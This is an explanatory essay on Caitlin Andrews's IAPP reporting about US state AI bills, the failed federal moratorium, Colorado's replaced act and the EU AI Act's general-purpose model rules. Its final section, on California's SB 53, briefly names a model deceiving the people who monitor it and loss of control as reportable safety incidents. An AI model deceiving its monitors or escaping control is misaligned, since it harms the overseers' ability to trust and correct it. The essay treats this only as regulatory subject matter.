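# Caitlin Andrews's reporting for the IAPP on US state AI laws and the EU AI Act

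## Caitlin Andrews, the IAPP and the laws she covered

Caitlin Andrews is an American reporter who covered artificial intelligence for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body for people who handle privacy and AI compliance. She reported on US states passing and rejecting the country's first broad AI laws, Congress considering whether to stop them, and the European Union preparing to apply new rules to the companies that build large AI models. The IAPP now lists her as a former staff writer, and she covers housing in Maine.

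Andrews comes from New Hampshire, graduated from the state university in 2014 and worked for two local newspapers, Foster's Daily Democrat and the Concord Monitor, according to The Maine Monitor, a nonprofit news service that later hired her. In 2019 she moved to Maine to cover politics. Within a few days that autumn she wrote for the Bangor Daily News about a congressman's hesitation over the first impeachment inquiry into Donald Trump, a propane explosion in Farmington and the members of a state climate council. In November 2021 she and Michael Shepherd reported in the same paper that Maine voters had rejected a $1 billion hydropower corridor. An author note at The Maine Monitor lists her main subjects over most of a decade as government accountability, health care and right-to-know issues (disputes over public access to government records).

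At the IAPP, Andrews covered AI and contributed to the daily and weekly newsletters, according to her staff biography (IAPP, *Caitlin Andrews*). The beat still called for a statehouse reporter's skills, because a state AI bill has sponsors, amendments, floor votes and a governor who may veto it. When Virginia's governor vetoed an AI bill in March 2025, Andrews reported the margins by which it had passed and the vote needed to override the veto, and noted that the governor could have sent it back with amendments (Andrews, 2025, *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*).

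The dates of Andrews's IAPP job have to be inferred from her work before and after it. The Maine Monitor's *Caitlin Andrews joins The Monitor as housing reporter* places her at the Maine statehouse in 2022 and 2023, so she most likely moved to the IAPP in 2023 or later. She was there by the time of the Virginia veto and still there in August 2025, when she previewed a session due to open on 21 August in *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*. By 7 October 2026 she was back at the Monitor, writing about the housing plans of the candidates for governor in *How Maine's next governor may address housing shortage*, so she left the IAPP at some point in the fourteen months between. Her old IAPP articles now have "Former Staff Writer" in the contributor line, but the closing line still describes her as a staff writer, as she was when they were published.

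### The IAPP and its readers

The IAPP is a not-for-profit founded in 2000, with more than 100,000 professionals in 155 countries, according to its *Mission and background*. Many of them hold its certifications, three in privacy and a newer one in AI governance. Its members work in data protection, information security, legal compliance and risk management. Andrews's articles end with a notice that reading them can earn credit toward continuing professional education, which suggests that people read them for work. Many of these readers will have to explain a new law to an employer or a client.

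The IAPP calls itself policy neutral. In practice, it takes no side on whether a bill should pass, but it publishes writers who do and labels their work as opinion. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan (2025), the IAPP's managing director in Washington, wrote about Connecticut's privacy law in *A view from DC*, a column with the word "opinion" at the top and an editor's note about neutrality beneath it. Giving his own view, he called the bill's new threshold for covering a business a "hair-trigger" and compared its sponsor to a mad scientist.

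Andrews's account of the Virginia veto quotes the governor, who opposed the bill, a privacy group that found it too weak and another group that considered it a good start. She also wrote that the veto "could signal a rough road ahead" for comprehensive AI bills. Her news stories occasionally include forecasts like this, which she doesn't attribute to a source. They are about what will happen and don't reveal her opinion of the bills.

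The readership also shapes the questions Andrews covers. In *How to contribute to The Privacy Advisor*, an older guide for outside writers, Carson asked for practical, "how to" advice that would help privacy professionals do their jobs better. In its current guidelines, the IAPP asks for plain language, bars promotional pieces and promises fact-checking. Those rules apply only to outside authors, but staff write for the same readers, who first need a story about a law to tell them what it requires, of whom, by when and with what penalty. Andrews's Colorado preview opens with the start date of the special session and the date the law was due to take effect.

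### Two kinds of state AI law

Most of the state bills Andrews covered regulate either the use of AI in decisions that matter greatly to the person concerned or the most powerful models, whatever their use.

The Colorado AI Act of 2024 is the standard example of a law that regulates how AI is used. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, which are those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about people. A decision is consequential if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to work, credit, housing, education, health care or a few other things. Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024), in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that a "substantial factor" is something the AI system generates that helps in making the decision and could change the outcome. A spreadsheet or spell-checker falls outside the law unless someone uses it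 to make such decisions or as a substantial factor in them.

Suppose a bank buys software that scores loan applicants. The company that built the software is the *developer* and the bank is the *deployer*, and the act, as Colorado passed it, gave them different work:

- The developer had to give the bank a summary of the training data, the system's known limitations, an account of how it had tested for bias, and instructions for monitoring the software in use.
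- The bank had to run a risk management program and carry out an impact assessment every year, with another within ninety days of any substantial change to the system.
- The bank had to tell applicants about the system no later than the moment it used it to decide. An applicant it turned down would get the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with a human reviewer where that was technically feasible.

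Both companies also had a general duty to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful differential treatment, on protected grounds, that results from the use of an AI system. A company that did everything on the list was presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the state could try to prove otherwise. If either company learned that the software had caused such discrimination, it had ninety days to tell the attorney general. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it.

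The act did not prescribe any particular test for bias. Rice and colleagues at the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, see some sense in this, because a New York City hiring law had specified audits and drawn criticism for requiring immature standards or the wrong metrics. Civil society groups objected that a company free to choose its own test has a lot of room to declare itself fair. Industry complained that developers are badly placed to detect discrimination by their customers. Both objections came up again as other states copied the design.

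California's SB 1047, also from 2024, was a bill to regulate frontier models, the most capable general AI models. Laws usually identify these models by the computing power or money used to train them. SB 1047 used both, covering models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Companies would have had to screen and audit these models for cybersecurity and infrastructure risks, and the state attorney general could have sued if a model caused mass harm. The bill was vetoed. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the bill, called the veto disappointing and cited the $100 million threshold in its response (CAIP, 2024).

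The two designs cover different systems. A cheap program that filters résumés is high-risk in the Colorado sense but far below any frontier threshold. A model that cost several hundred million dollars and mostly helps people write emails is above the threshold but not high-risk. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and so put strict standards on basic functions just because a large model performed them. Supporters of frontier laws answer that a model capable of helping someone attack a power grid is dangerous before anyone deploys it in a bank or a hospital, so a law about uses would apply too late. A state can have both kinds of law. California returned to frontier models in 2025 with SB 53.

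### The EU AI Act and general-purpose models

The EU AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, combines both ideas. It has rules for high-risk uses and a separate set for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which it defines as models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act takes effect in phases. The GPAI duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini had told its clients to expect in *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

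Those duties fall on the *provider*, the company that puts the model on the market. Every GPAI provider has to document its model and have a policy for obeying EU copyright law. A provider whose model poses systemic risk, meaning the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, must also assess that risk, reduce it and keep the model secure. Andrews noted in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless they pose systemic risk.

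If the bank's loan software runs on another company's large language model, that company must meet the GPAI duties whether or not any bank uses the model. The act's other rules separately cover the bank's use of the model to judge borrowers. This is why "high-risk" and "systemic risk" should not be used interchangeably. "High-risk" refers to what a system does to a person in a particular decision, while "systemic risk" refers to what a model could do at scale.

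A voluntary code of practice gives GPAI providers one way to show that they comply. They may decline to sign it and prove compliance by other means, though Wilson Sonsini warned that regulators might scrutinize those providers more closely. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the European Commission's AI Office would be able to enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for models already on the market. When Andrews covered the code in the summer of 2025, companies were deciding whether to sign it weeks before the rules became binding and at least some months before the AI Office could enforce them.

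### Federal preemption

The EU wrote one set of AI rules for all its member states. The United States had state laws but no general federal AI law, so Americans debated whether states should be allowed to regulate AI before the federal government did.

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so courts apply the federal statute when it conflicts with a state one. Congress can also specify in a statute which kinds of state law it displaces, and the scope can depend on a few words. A clause against state laws that "regulate AI" might displace only Colorado's act, or it might also displace a deepfake law and the part of a privacy law that covers automated decisions. Companies that want preemption usually complain of a *patchwork* of differing state laws that they must obey at the same time. Their opponents reply that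 the states are acting because Congress has not.

In her Virginia story, Andrews mentioned that some AI builders were asking the White House for a narrow federal law to override the states. A few months later, Congress took up a broader measure, a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, later reduced to five, without putting a federal AI code in their place. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the proposal tied the pause to federal broadband funding, which puts pressure on states through their budgets. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) estimated that the moratorium could have affected more than 1,000 state bills. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the budget bill.

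### Which articles are hers

Several people at the IAPP wrote about the same events, so a colleague's work is easily credited to Andrews. Joe Duball, the news editor, covered Newsom's veto in IAPP's *Last-minute legislative decisions shape California's AI, privacy regimes* (2024). Like Andrews, he came from newspapers, after six years in sports journalism, according to IAPP's *Joseph Duball*. Alex LaCasse covered AI regulation as early as 2023, in *What's next for potential global AI regulation, best practices* (LaCasse, 2023), a report from the association's annual summit. Jedidiah Bracy also wrote about AI law for the IAPP, and Zweifel-Keegan wrote his column.

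An article counts as Andrews's if the IAPP names her as its author or credits her with a contribution. Her name is on the stories about the Virginia veto, the Senate vote, the EU code and the run-up to Colorado's special session. Unsigned newsletter items do not count, even though her job included writing for the newsletters.

The opinions in Andrews's articles belong to the people she quotes. "Told the IAPP" means somebody spoke or wrote to the newsroom. Much of the other quoted material comes from veto messages, floor speeches and press releases. In the story on the EU code, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act, gave the IAPP a statement. The remarks of Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, come from the Commission's own announcement, where one would expect her to praise the code.

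## State AI bills from Colorado's act to Virginia's veto, 2024 to March 2025

### Colorado's act and the Connecticut bill behind it

Colorado's legislature passed the state's AI Act on 8 May 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May with a letter setting out his doubts. He had "reservations" and wanted legislators to "fine tune" the law so that it would not hold back new technology in the state, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Governor Signs Comprehensive AI Bill* (2024). Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reported that he also complained of a "complex compliance regime" and asked for significant improvements before the law took effect. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

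State privacy laws usually apply only to companies above some threshold of revenue or data. Rice and colleagues pointed out that Colorado's AI Act applied to anyone doing business in the state who built or used a high-risk system, with limited exemptions for small deployers. Polis also asked the legislature to focus on intentional discrimination. The act's definition seems to include disparate impact too, where a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. For example, a bank's software might turn down more Black applicants because it gives weight to ZIP codes, even if it has no data on race and nobody at the bank intended that result. Federal regulators, data scientists and civil rights advocates have argued that rules against AI discrimination need to include disparate impact.

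In addition to notices and assessments, the act required developers and deployers to publish summaries of their high-risk systems on their websites. A company had a defense against the attorney general if it fixed its own violations and followed a recognized risk framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The IAPP's story on the Colorado vote has no byline, so it may not be by Andrews. She had covered the plan behind the act six months earlier, in an IAPP report of 3 November 2023 that the law firm WilmerHale cites under her name. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, had told an IAPP conference about an informal group of about 100 lawmakers and staff from almost 30 states. The idea came from his conversations with Robert Rodriguez, a Colorado senator, while each was writing a privacy law. Maroney thought states could move faster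 than Congress and that shared definitions would make it easier for companies to comply. Andrews quoted only Maroney, so the report gave a sponsor's case and no opposing view.

She also noted that Connecticut's AI bill that year began with ambitious rules but ended up placing most of its duties on state agencies. Maroney tried again in 2024 with Senate Bill 2, which passed the state Senate 24–12, with Democrats in favor and Republicans opposed, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *State Senate Passes Landmark AI Legislation* (2024). Lazzaro (2024) reported in *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out* that Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened a veto and argued against regulating AI state by state. The bill died in the House.

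Rodriguez had worked with Maroney on the Colorado act, which closely mirrors SB 2, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's (EPIC) *Colorado is first state to pass broad AI legislation* (2024). The plan had been for states to pass matching laws, but so far only Colorado had passed one. The IAPP's brief on the Connecticut Senate vote is unsigned too.

### California's SB 1047

In early September 2024, days after the California Assembly passed SB 1047, Andrews described the bill in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. She reported that it set a $10 million threshold for modifying a model, in addition to the $100 million threshold for training one. A company that had never trained a large model could therefore come under the bill by adapting someone else's.

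These companies would have had to check whether their models posed cybersecurity or infrastructure risks or could help develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They would also have had to publish statements about their safety testing, and a new state board would have worked on auditing standards. If a company's AI caused a catastrophe, the attorney general could have sued and sought a court order.

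Legislators had softened the bill by then. Developers had to take "reasonable care" over the safety of their models instead of providing "reasonable assurance". Roughly, this meant they had to take sensible precautions but didn't have to vouch for the result. Open-source models, which other people can download and change, got some protection. Andrews wrote, citing TechCrunch, that many of the changes followed suggestions from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that companies like itself could probably manage the burden.

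Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called it a "light touch" measure that turned the largest companies' existing promises into law. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, also compared the bill to the voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House. He argued that AI companies should not "grade their own homework" any more than drug or aircraft makers do.

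This is a decent argument about large laboratories that had already promised to test their models, but it is weaker for open-source developers, the main concern of Joel Burke, a policy analyst at Mozilla. Burke thought that requiring them to assure the state that nobody would use their products for particular purposes was an undue burden, and he preferred to deal with harms as they arose. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI also told Wiener that the bill's definitions were vague and that its computing thresholds would become obsolete.

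OpenAI, another opponent, wanted the federal government to handle AI safety. Wiener agreed that this would be ideal but doubted it would happen, and said that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI took neither side. Zhang doubted that other governments would copy California or the EU on AI as they had on privacy, because several Asian countries were taking different approaches.

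Supporters get more space in the story. Andrews quotes about 160 words from Wiener, Anthropic and Bengio combined and about 90 from Burke, some of which are only about who was watching the bill. But the supporters' quotes come from public statements, a letter and an op-ed, while Burke and Zhang spoke to the IAPP. Andrews also paraphrases much of Burke's case.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. He objected that it ignored how a system was used, which reads almost like an argument for Colorado's design. Wiener replied, according to Joe Duball's IAPP report, that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions" and that nobody could enforce their voluntary promises.

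Duball also wrote that Anthropic eventually argued that the bill's core aims would reduce innovation. This is hard to reconcile with the letter Andrews quoted, and the remarks Duball included from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark don't support it. Clark called the bill "a promising first step".

### Virginia's House Bill 2094

Virginia was the first state in 2025 to pass a bill regulating how companies use certain kinds of AI. In *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*, Andrews called the bill a litmus test now that the Trump administration had made clear its skepticism about regulating AI.

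House Bill 2094 was a lighter version of the Colorado act. The bill required developers of high-risk systems to disclose the systems' purpose, risks and limits, and to summarize how they had tested for performance and reduced discrimination. Deployers would have had to keep a risk management policy and take reasonable care to protect consumers. A company that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, would have counted as complying.

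Virginia's bill left out several of Colorado's requirements. Its high-risk list didn't include access to government services such as Medicaid and food assistance. The bill didn't require companies to make public disclosures or tell consumers about an incident, or developers to summarize their training data. It did require a deployer that fine-tuned a system (trained it further for its own purposes) to say in its impact assessment what data it had used.

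Andrews reported a penalty of $1,000 to $10,000. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Heads to Governor's Desk in Virginia* described two tiers, with up to $1,000 for an ordinary violation and up to $10,000 for a willful one. If the law firm is right, $1,000 was the maximum for ordinary violations, and Andrews's readers would have overestimated those fines.

The bill's sponsor, Michelle Lopes Maldonado, told a committee that every stakeholder had gotten some of what they wanted but not all of it. Adam Cappio of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of generative AI, liked the bill's clear standards but conceded that it might shift too much work from developers to deployers. Verizon and the state's broadband association supported the amended version.

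Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill. January argued that it is often hard to tell whether discrimination comes from the training data or from the person who signs off on the decision, and wanted remedies that worked the same way online and offline. EPIC opposed the bill as too weak. It objected to the exemptions for insurers and health care, and to a definition limited to systems intended to make automated consequential decisions. A company could decide for itself that the definition didn't cover its use of AI and ignore the law. The story quotes about twice as many words from Maldonado and Cappio as from the two opponents.

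The bill passed 21–19 in the Senate and 51–47 in the House. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March 2025, according to the law firm Steptoe. That was the last day he had to act. An override needed two-thirds in each chamber, which in the Senate meant six more votes than the bill had received.

Andrews reported that Governor Youngkin justified the veto by saying that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and libel already protected consumers, that a "rigid framework" could not keep up with the industry, and that small companies without large legal departments would suffer most. His point about existing law is only partly convincing. Rice and colleagues, writing about Colorado, found wide agreement that civil rights law applies to AI in theory, but civil rights experts thought the law lagged far behind the technology.

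EPIC welcomed the veto because it wanted a stronger law. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) said that these systems urgently needed regulation but that loopholes would have made this bill "almost meaningless in practice". Kara Williams, an EPIC law fellow, told the IAPP that other states must not repeat Virginia's mistakes. Her words also appear in EPIC's public statement of 25 March, so Andrews probably used a prepared comment.

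Andrews gave people pleased with the veto more than twice as many quoted words as Jai Jaisimha, the Transparency Coalition co-founder who hoped legislators would try again. She also quoted Brett Guthrie, a Republican committee chair in Congress, warning against overregulation, and wrote that the veto fit the priorities of the White House and the Republican Congress. It did, but the Democratic governors Newsom and Lamont had also stopped ambitious AI bills in 2024.

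### After the veto

Andrews's suggestion that the veto might mean a "rough road" for comprehensive AI bills proved largely right over the next year. Legislators introduced dozens of bills based on the Colorado and Connecticut texts in 2025, but Colorado was still the only state to have enacted one at the time of MultiState's *Consumer Protection Bills Addressing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025). About 9% of the AI bills tracked in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) became law, and most of those concerned government use of AI or state investment.

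In September 2025, Andrews wrote in *Why targeted AI action could be the path for US regulation* that comprehensive solutions "remain elusive". At an IAPP conference, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and Texas had predicted more progress on narrower subjects such as children's safety online and AI-generated media. By its spring 2026 summit, the IAPP was telling members that the wave of state regulation expected after Colorado's act "has not materialized" (IAPP's *Navigating the State AI Landscape* (2026)).

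Connecticut is the obvious test of the forecast, because Maroney kept reintroducing his bill. In May 2025 a late-night deal narrowed SB 2 and won it Republican votes in the Senate, CT Mirror reported. *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them* (Craven, 2025) reports that the bill passed 32–4 after supporters removed the most disputed sections. The House never voted on it. Maroney later called the final version "more of a disclosure bill" in an article on the Connecticut Food Association's site.

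A year later he succeeded. Senate Bill 5 passed the Senate 32–4 and the House 131–17, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026), and Lamont signed it in late May 2026. Those margins make the bill look like a strong counterexample to Andrews's forecast.

Whether Connecticut's SB5 is a comprehensive AI law depends on what counts as comprehensive. Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) told companies to prepare governance programs and risk assessments. Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) also called the law comprehensive but found no requirement for either in the employment rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) described it as several distinct bills joined into one, not a "broad governance statute". Davis Polk's *Connecticut enacts sweeping AI legislation addressing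 multiple AI applications and use cases* estimated that most states would probably have passed six separate bills.

SB 5 regulates companion chatbots, requires developers to mark synthetic images and audio, and protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. Holland & Knight compared the whistleblower rules with California's, which gives some support to another of Andrews's forecasts, that the California legislature's backing for SB 1047 might make the state a bellwether whether or not the bill became law.

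The part of SB 5 closest to the Colorado act covers only employment, so it does not apply to rejected borrowers. If software is a substantial factor in turning down a job applicant, the employer must explain the main reasons and let the applicant see and correct the data, but need not offer an appeal. The law creates no separate duty to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", but it brings automated hiring tools under the state's existing ban on employment discrimination.

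Most of what had made the Colorado design comprehensive was gone by the time Connecticut passed a law, and Colorado scaled back its own act the same month, as *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026) reported. January, who had left the Chamber of Progress by then, told CT Mirror (2026) in April 2026 that Connecticut's narrower bill, SB 5, was "kind of a Frankenstein approach".

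The Virginia veto's role in this is less clear, because Lamont had objected to Maroney's bill a year before Youngkin vetoed Virginia's, and Polis had asked for changes to Colorado's act on the day he signed it.

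## The failed moratorium and the state laws that followed, May to autumn 2025

### From the House committee to the Senate floor

Seven weeks after Virginia's veto, Republicans in Congress tried to block enforcement of state AI laws nationwide. Early on 14 May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 29–24 to advance a ten-year moratorium as part of the federal budget bill. Bracy reported the vote in *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*, and Andrews contributed reporting.

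The budget bill was a reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most disputed bills need 60 votes. The Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of such bills, and the National Conference of State Legislatures argued that the moratorium broke this rule. The bill put $500 million into AI systems, and Brett Guthrie, the committee's chair, connected the moratorium to that spending by saying state laws could jeopardize the project.

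Daniel Pietragallo, a former senior assistant attorney general of Colorado, thought the drafters had handled the procedural problem well and gave the provision "a really decent chance" of becoming law. He also thought it would affect far more than AI acts. As he read it, the provision would have prevented Colorado from acting against companies that ignored people's right under its privacy law to opt out of automated decisions. The one way around it he saw was for a state to sue over the same conduct as an unfair or deceptive practice, without mentioning automated decisions.

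State lawmakers from Colorado, Connecticut, Virginia and several other states signed a letter against the moratorium. Governor Polis, who had signed the Colorado act a year earlier, supported the moratorium. His spokesman said a pause would give Congress time to find "a true 50-state solution".

The House approved the provision, and the Senate changed the ban to a "temporary pause" under which states that wanted federal broadband money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Joe Duball reported for the IAPP in June that the Senate parliamentarian had asked whether the condition covered the whole $42 billion broadband fund or only a $500 million allocation. A state might give up its share of $500 million to keep a law it cared about, but few could afford to lose their share of $42 billion. Duball expected the broader reading to add to the Republican opposition.

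Andrews's own article covers the moratorium's defeat in the Senate. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the provision, negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, its main sponsor in the Senate. They cut the pause to five years, made exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses, and kept the broadband condition. Less than 24 hours later, Blackburn abandoned the deal, saying it could lead to greater harm, and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99–1 on 1 July.

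The moratorium was less unpopular than that margin suggests. Andrews reported that Blackburn was one of four Republican senators who had openly opposed it from the start, and that the compromise had momentum until she withdrew her support. Cruz then voted to remove his own proposal. Senators who wanted to override state laws had little reason to go on record for a provision that had already failed, so the vote is weak evidence of how the same senators would treat a better-drafted one.

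### A patchwork of laws or a patchwork of rulings

Supporters of the moratorium argued that differing state laws would make compliance harder and so slow companies down. Andrews gives this case in her own words and adds a statement from Linda Moore, who runs the trade association TechNet. Moore praised Washington's progress and looked forward to "smart AI policy", but the quoted words contain no argument about state laws. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, made a better argument in Duball's report. He said the patchwork of state privacy laws had become "manageable" because those laws share concepts, and he doubted that AI laws would have as much in common. He was most worried about states writing separate rules for frontier models.

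Katie Fry Hester, a Maryland state senator, told the IAPP that legislators were already working together to limit the patchwork. They had achieved little by then, since only Colorado had passed the text that several states had planned to share. But that also weakens the industry's complaint, because companies have to comply only with bills that become law, not with all of the more than 1,000 AI bills that Rossen counted in six months.

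The case for state authority takes up most of Andrews's article. Blackburn told the Senate that Congress had failed to pass an online privacy law or her bills on AI imitations of people, and that the states had acted instead. Cantwell called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids", after the federal provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. A bipartisan group of state legislators working on AI policy said the threat had "further united us". Andrews also mentioned a letter from Republican governors, which shows that the dispute did not simply follow party lines. She quotes about three times as many words from the moratorium's opponents as from its supporters, though she was writing after the opponents had won.

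The compromise text would have stopped states from passing laws that burden the use of AI. Andrews cites the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, which warned that this restriction could produce many lawsuits and a different kind of patchwork.

A state might require banks to explain why they turned down a loan. The rule would cost more to follow if a complicated model made the decision, so a bank could argue that the rule burdens AI. Courts might disagree with each other about this, and companies would then have to keep track of rulings as well as statutes. The moratorium's exceptions would have raised similar questions, since a law on chatbots that talk to teenagers, for example, is both a child safety law and an AI law.

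CDT opposed the moratorium and so had a reason to predict trouble, but Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican who had just written Texas's AI law, also expected "thousands of court cases." Two opponents of the moratorium already disagreed about what it covered. Steve Elkins, the state lawmaker who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, thought its profiling rules would be blocked even though they never mention artificial intelligence. Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator, thought existing privacy laws would survive.

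Andrews warned that the moratorium could return when the bill went back to the House. It did not, but the White House took up the idea three weeks later.

### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July the Trump administration published a 28-page plan for AI policy. Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, described it as including another attempt to stop states from regulating AI. The plan could not displace any state law, so it relied on federal agencies:

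- Agencies with discretionary money for AI would consider a state's AI rules when deciding whether to fund it.
- The Federal Communications Commission would look into whether state AI rules interfered with its own work.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would review its past investigations and orders for anything that "unduly" burdened AI.

Andrews wrote that these provisions aimed to make states less willing to regulate. That is a fair description of the funding rule, but it fits the FTC review less well because the review concerned federal cases. Consumer Reports, which she also quoted, worried instead that the review would give developers free rein to build harmful products such as voice-cloning tools and sexual deepfakes.

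The plan also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. The passages Andrews quoted don't explain how to distinguish prudent laws from burdensome ones, which states with bills in committee would have needed to know. Peter Stockburger of the law firm Dentons told the IAPP that this part of the plan created more uncertainty for companies and that lighter federal regulation would not necessarily speed up adoption. The US Chamber of Commerce welcomed the plan as a remedy for conflicting state laws.

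The plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk management framework. This could have affected state law more directly than Andrews's article suggests, because Colorado's act gave companies a defense if they followed that framework or a similar one. Federal edits to the framework could therefore have changed what counted as good practice in Colorado.

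### New York and Texas

While Congress debated the moratorium, two large states passed quite different AI laws. New York's legislature approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a frontier model bill, on 12 June. Andrews reported in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that the bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model, review them every year and disclose safety incidents. It addressed "critical harm", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

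Assembly sponsor Alex Bores told the IAPP that the bill held companies to "even less than what they promised" in their voluntary commitments. Scott Wiener had defended SB 1047 in much the same way. The AI Alliance, an industry association whose members include IBM and Meta, replied that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of a model and might simply not offer advanced models in New York. It also complained that the bill required paperwork without defining an adequate safety measure. The second objection seems stronger than the first, because New York is a very large market to abandon.

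Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to change it. She said in her memo that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", which is close to what the AI Alliance had argued.

Alex LaCasse, not Andrews, reported for the IAPP on the Texas law, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on 22 June. It bans certain uses of AI, including manipulating people's behavior, discriminating against them and making deepfakes that exploit children. A company breaks the law only if it acts with intent, so a bank whose loan software disadvantages a group by accident has probably not broken it. Companies get 60 days to fix a violation, after which the attorney general can fine them $80,000 to $200,000 per violation. Capriglione said an insurer that wrongly rejected 5,000 homeowners could be liable for every rejection.

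Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, suspected that Texas had scaled the bill back partly to placate Congress. He did not think this would have worked, because the moratorium was too broad for any version of the law to survive.

### Colorado delays its act, then replaces it

In August 2025 Colorado's legislators met in a special session to revise their AI Act, which was due to take effect the next February. Andrews's preview explains well why they found this hard. David Stauss, a lawyer at Troutman Pepper Locke, told her that an earlier attempt had failed partly because developers and deployers could not agree on who was responsible for a model after its release. Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, wanted a delay but could not say what a "friendly" bill would contain, because her members disagreed. Consumer and labor groups opposed any delay and accused technology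 companies of changing their demands in Colorado while lobbying Congress to block the law altogether.

Robert Rodriguez, the act's author, had doubted that legislators could pass a bill in three days. They gave up after five days of talks, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025). They postponed the start date instead, and Polis signed the delay on 28 August. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* gave the new date as 30 June 2026. Andrews had written that people saw the session as the last chance to settle the disagreements before the law took effect, but the delay gave legislators another regular session.

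Colorado replaced the act with Senate Bill 26-189, which Polis signed on 14 May 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. By the time he signed it, Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to block the original act over its language on algorithmic discrimination, and the US Justice Department had joined the suit, as Duball reported in *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*.

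Under the new law, a bank that uses loan software no longer needs a risk management program or impact assessments, and neither the bank nor the developer has a duty of care. The bank must tell applicants when it uses software that "materially influences" the decision, and must send a second notice to anyone it turns down. Those applicants may be able to correct some of their data and ask for a human review. The developer still has to describe the software's intended uses, data, limits and known risks.

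Cunningham and Witt (2026) point out in *Colorado Legislature Doubles Back on Risk-Based AI Act* that the law also allows some liability where automated decisions break existing discrimination laws, and voids certain contract terms that make one company cover another's legal costs. These provisions seem to partly address the dispute between developers and deployers, since neither can shift all of the risk to the other by contract. How many decisions the law covers will depend on the attorney general, who must write rules defining "materially influences."

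Stauss had told Andrews in 2025 that he expected consumer groups to concede the right to appeal, a strict duty of care and the requirement to report discrimination to the attorney general. He was mostly right. The final law dropped the duty of care and the reporting requirement but kept a limited form of human review. Rodriguez, who also led the work on the replacement, told Colorado Public Radio that it was "not as comprehensive and I am not happy with that".

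### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. In her IAPP article, Andrews suggested that the law could be a bellwether and that states might turn to narrower transparency laws, since comprehensive bills had run into resistance from business, the federal government and some governors.

SB 53 mainly requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they make their models safe and which standards they use. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks their models might pose. Developers and the public can report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents include a loss of control that could kill or injure someone, or a model deceiving the people who monitor it. The law also protects employees who raise concerns and sets penalties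 of up to $1 million for violations.

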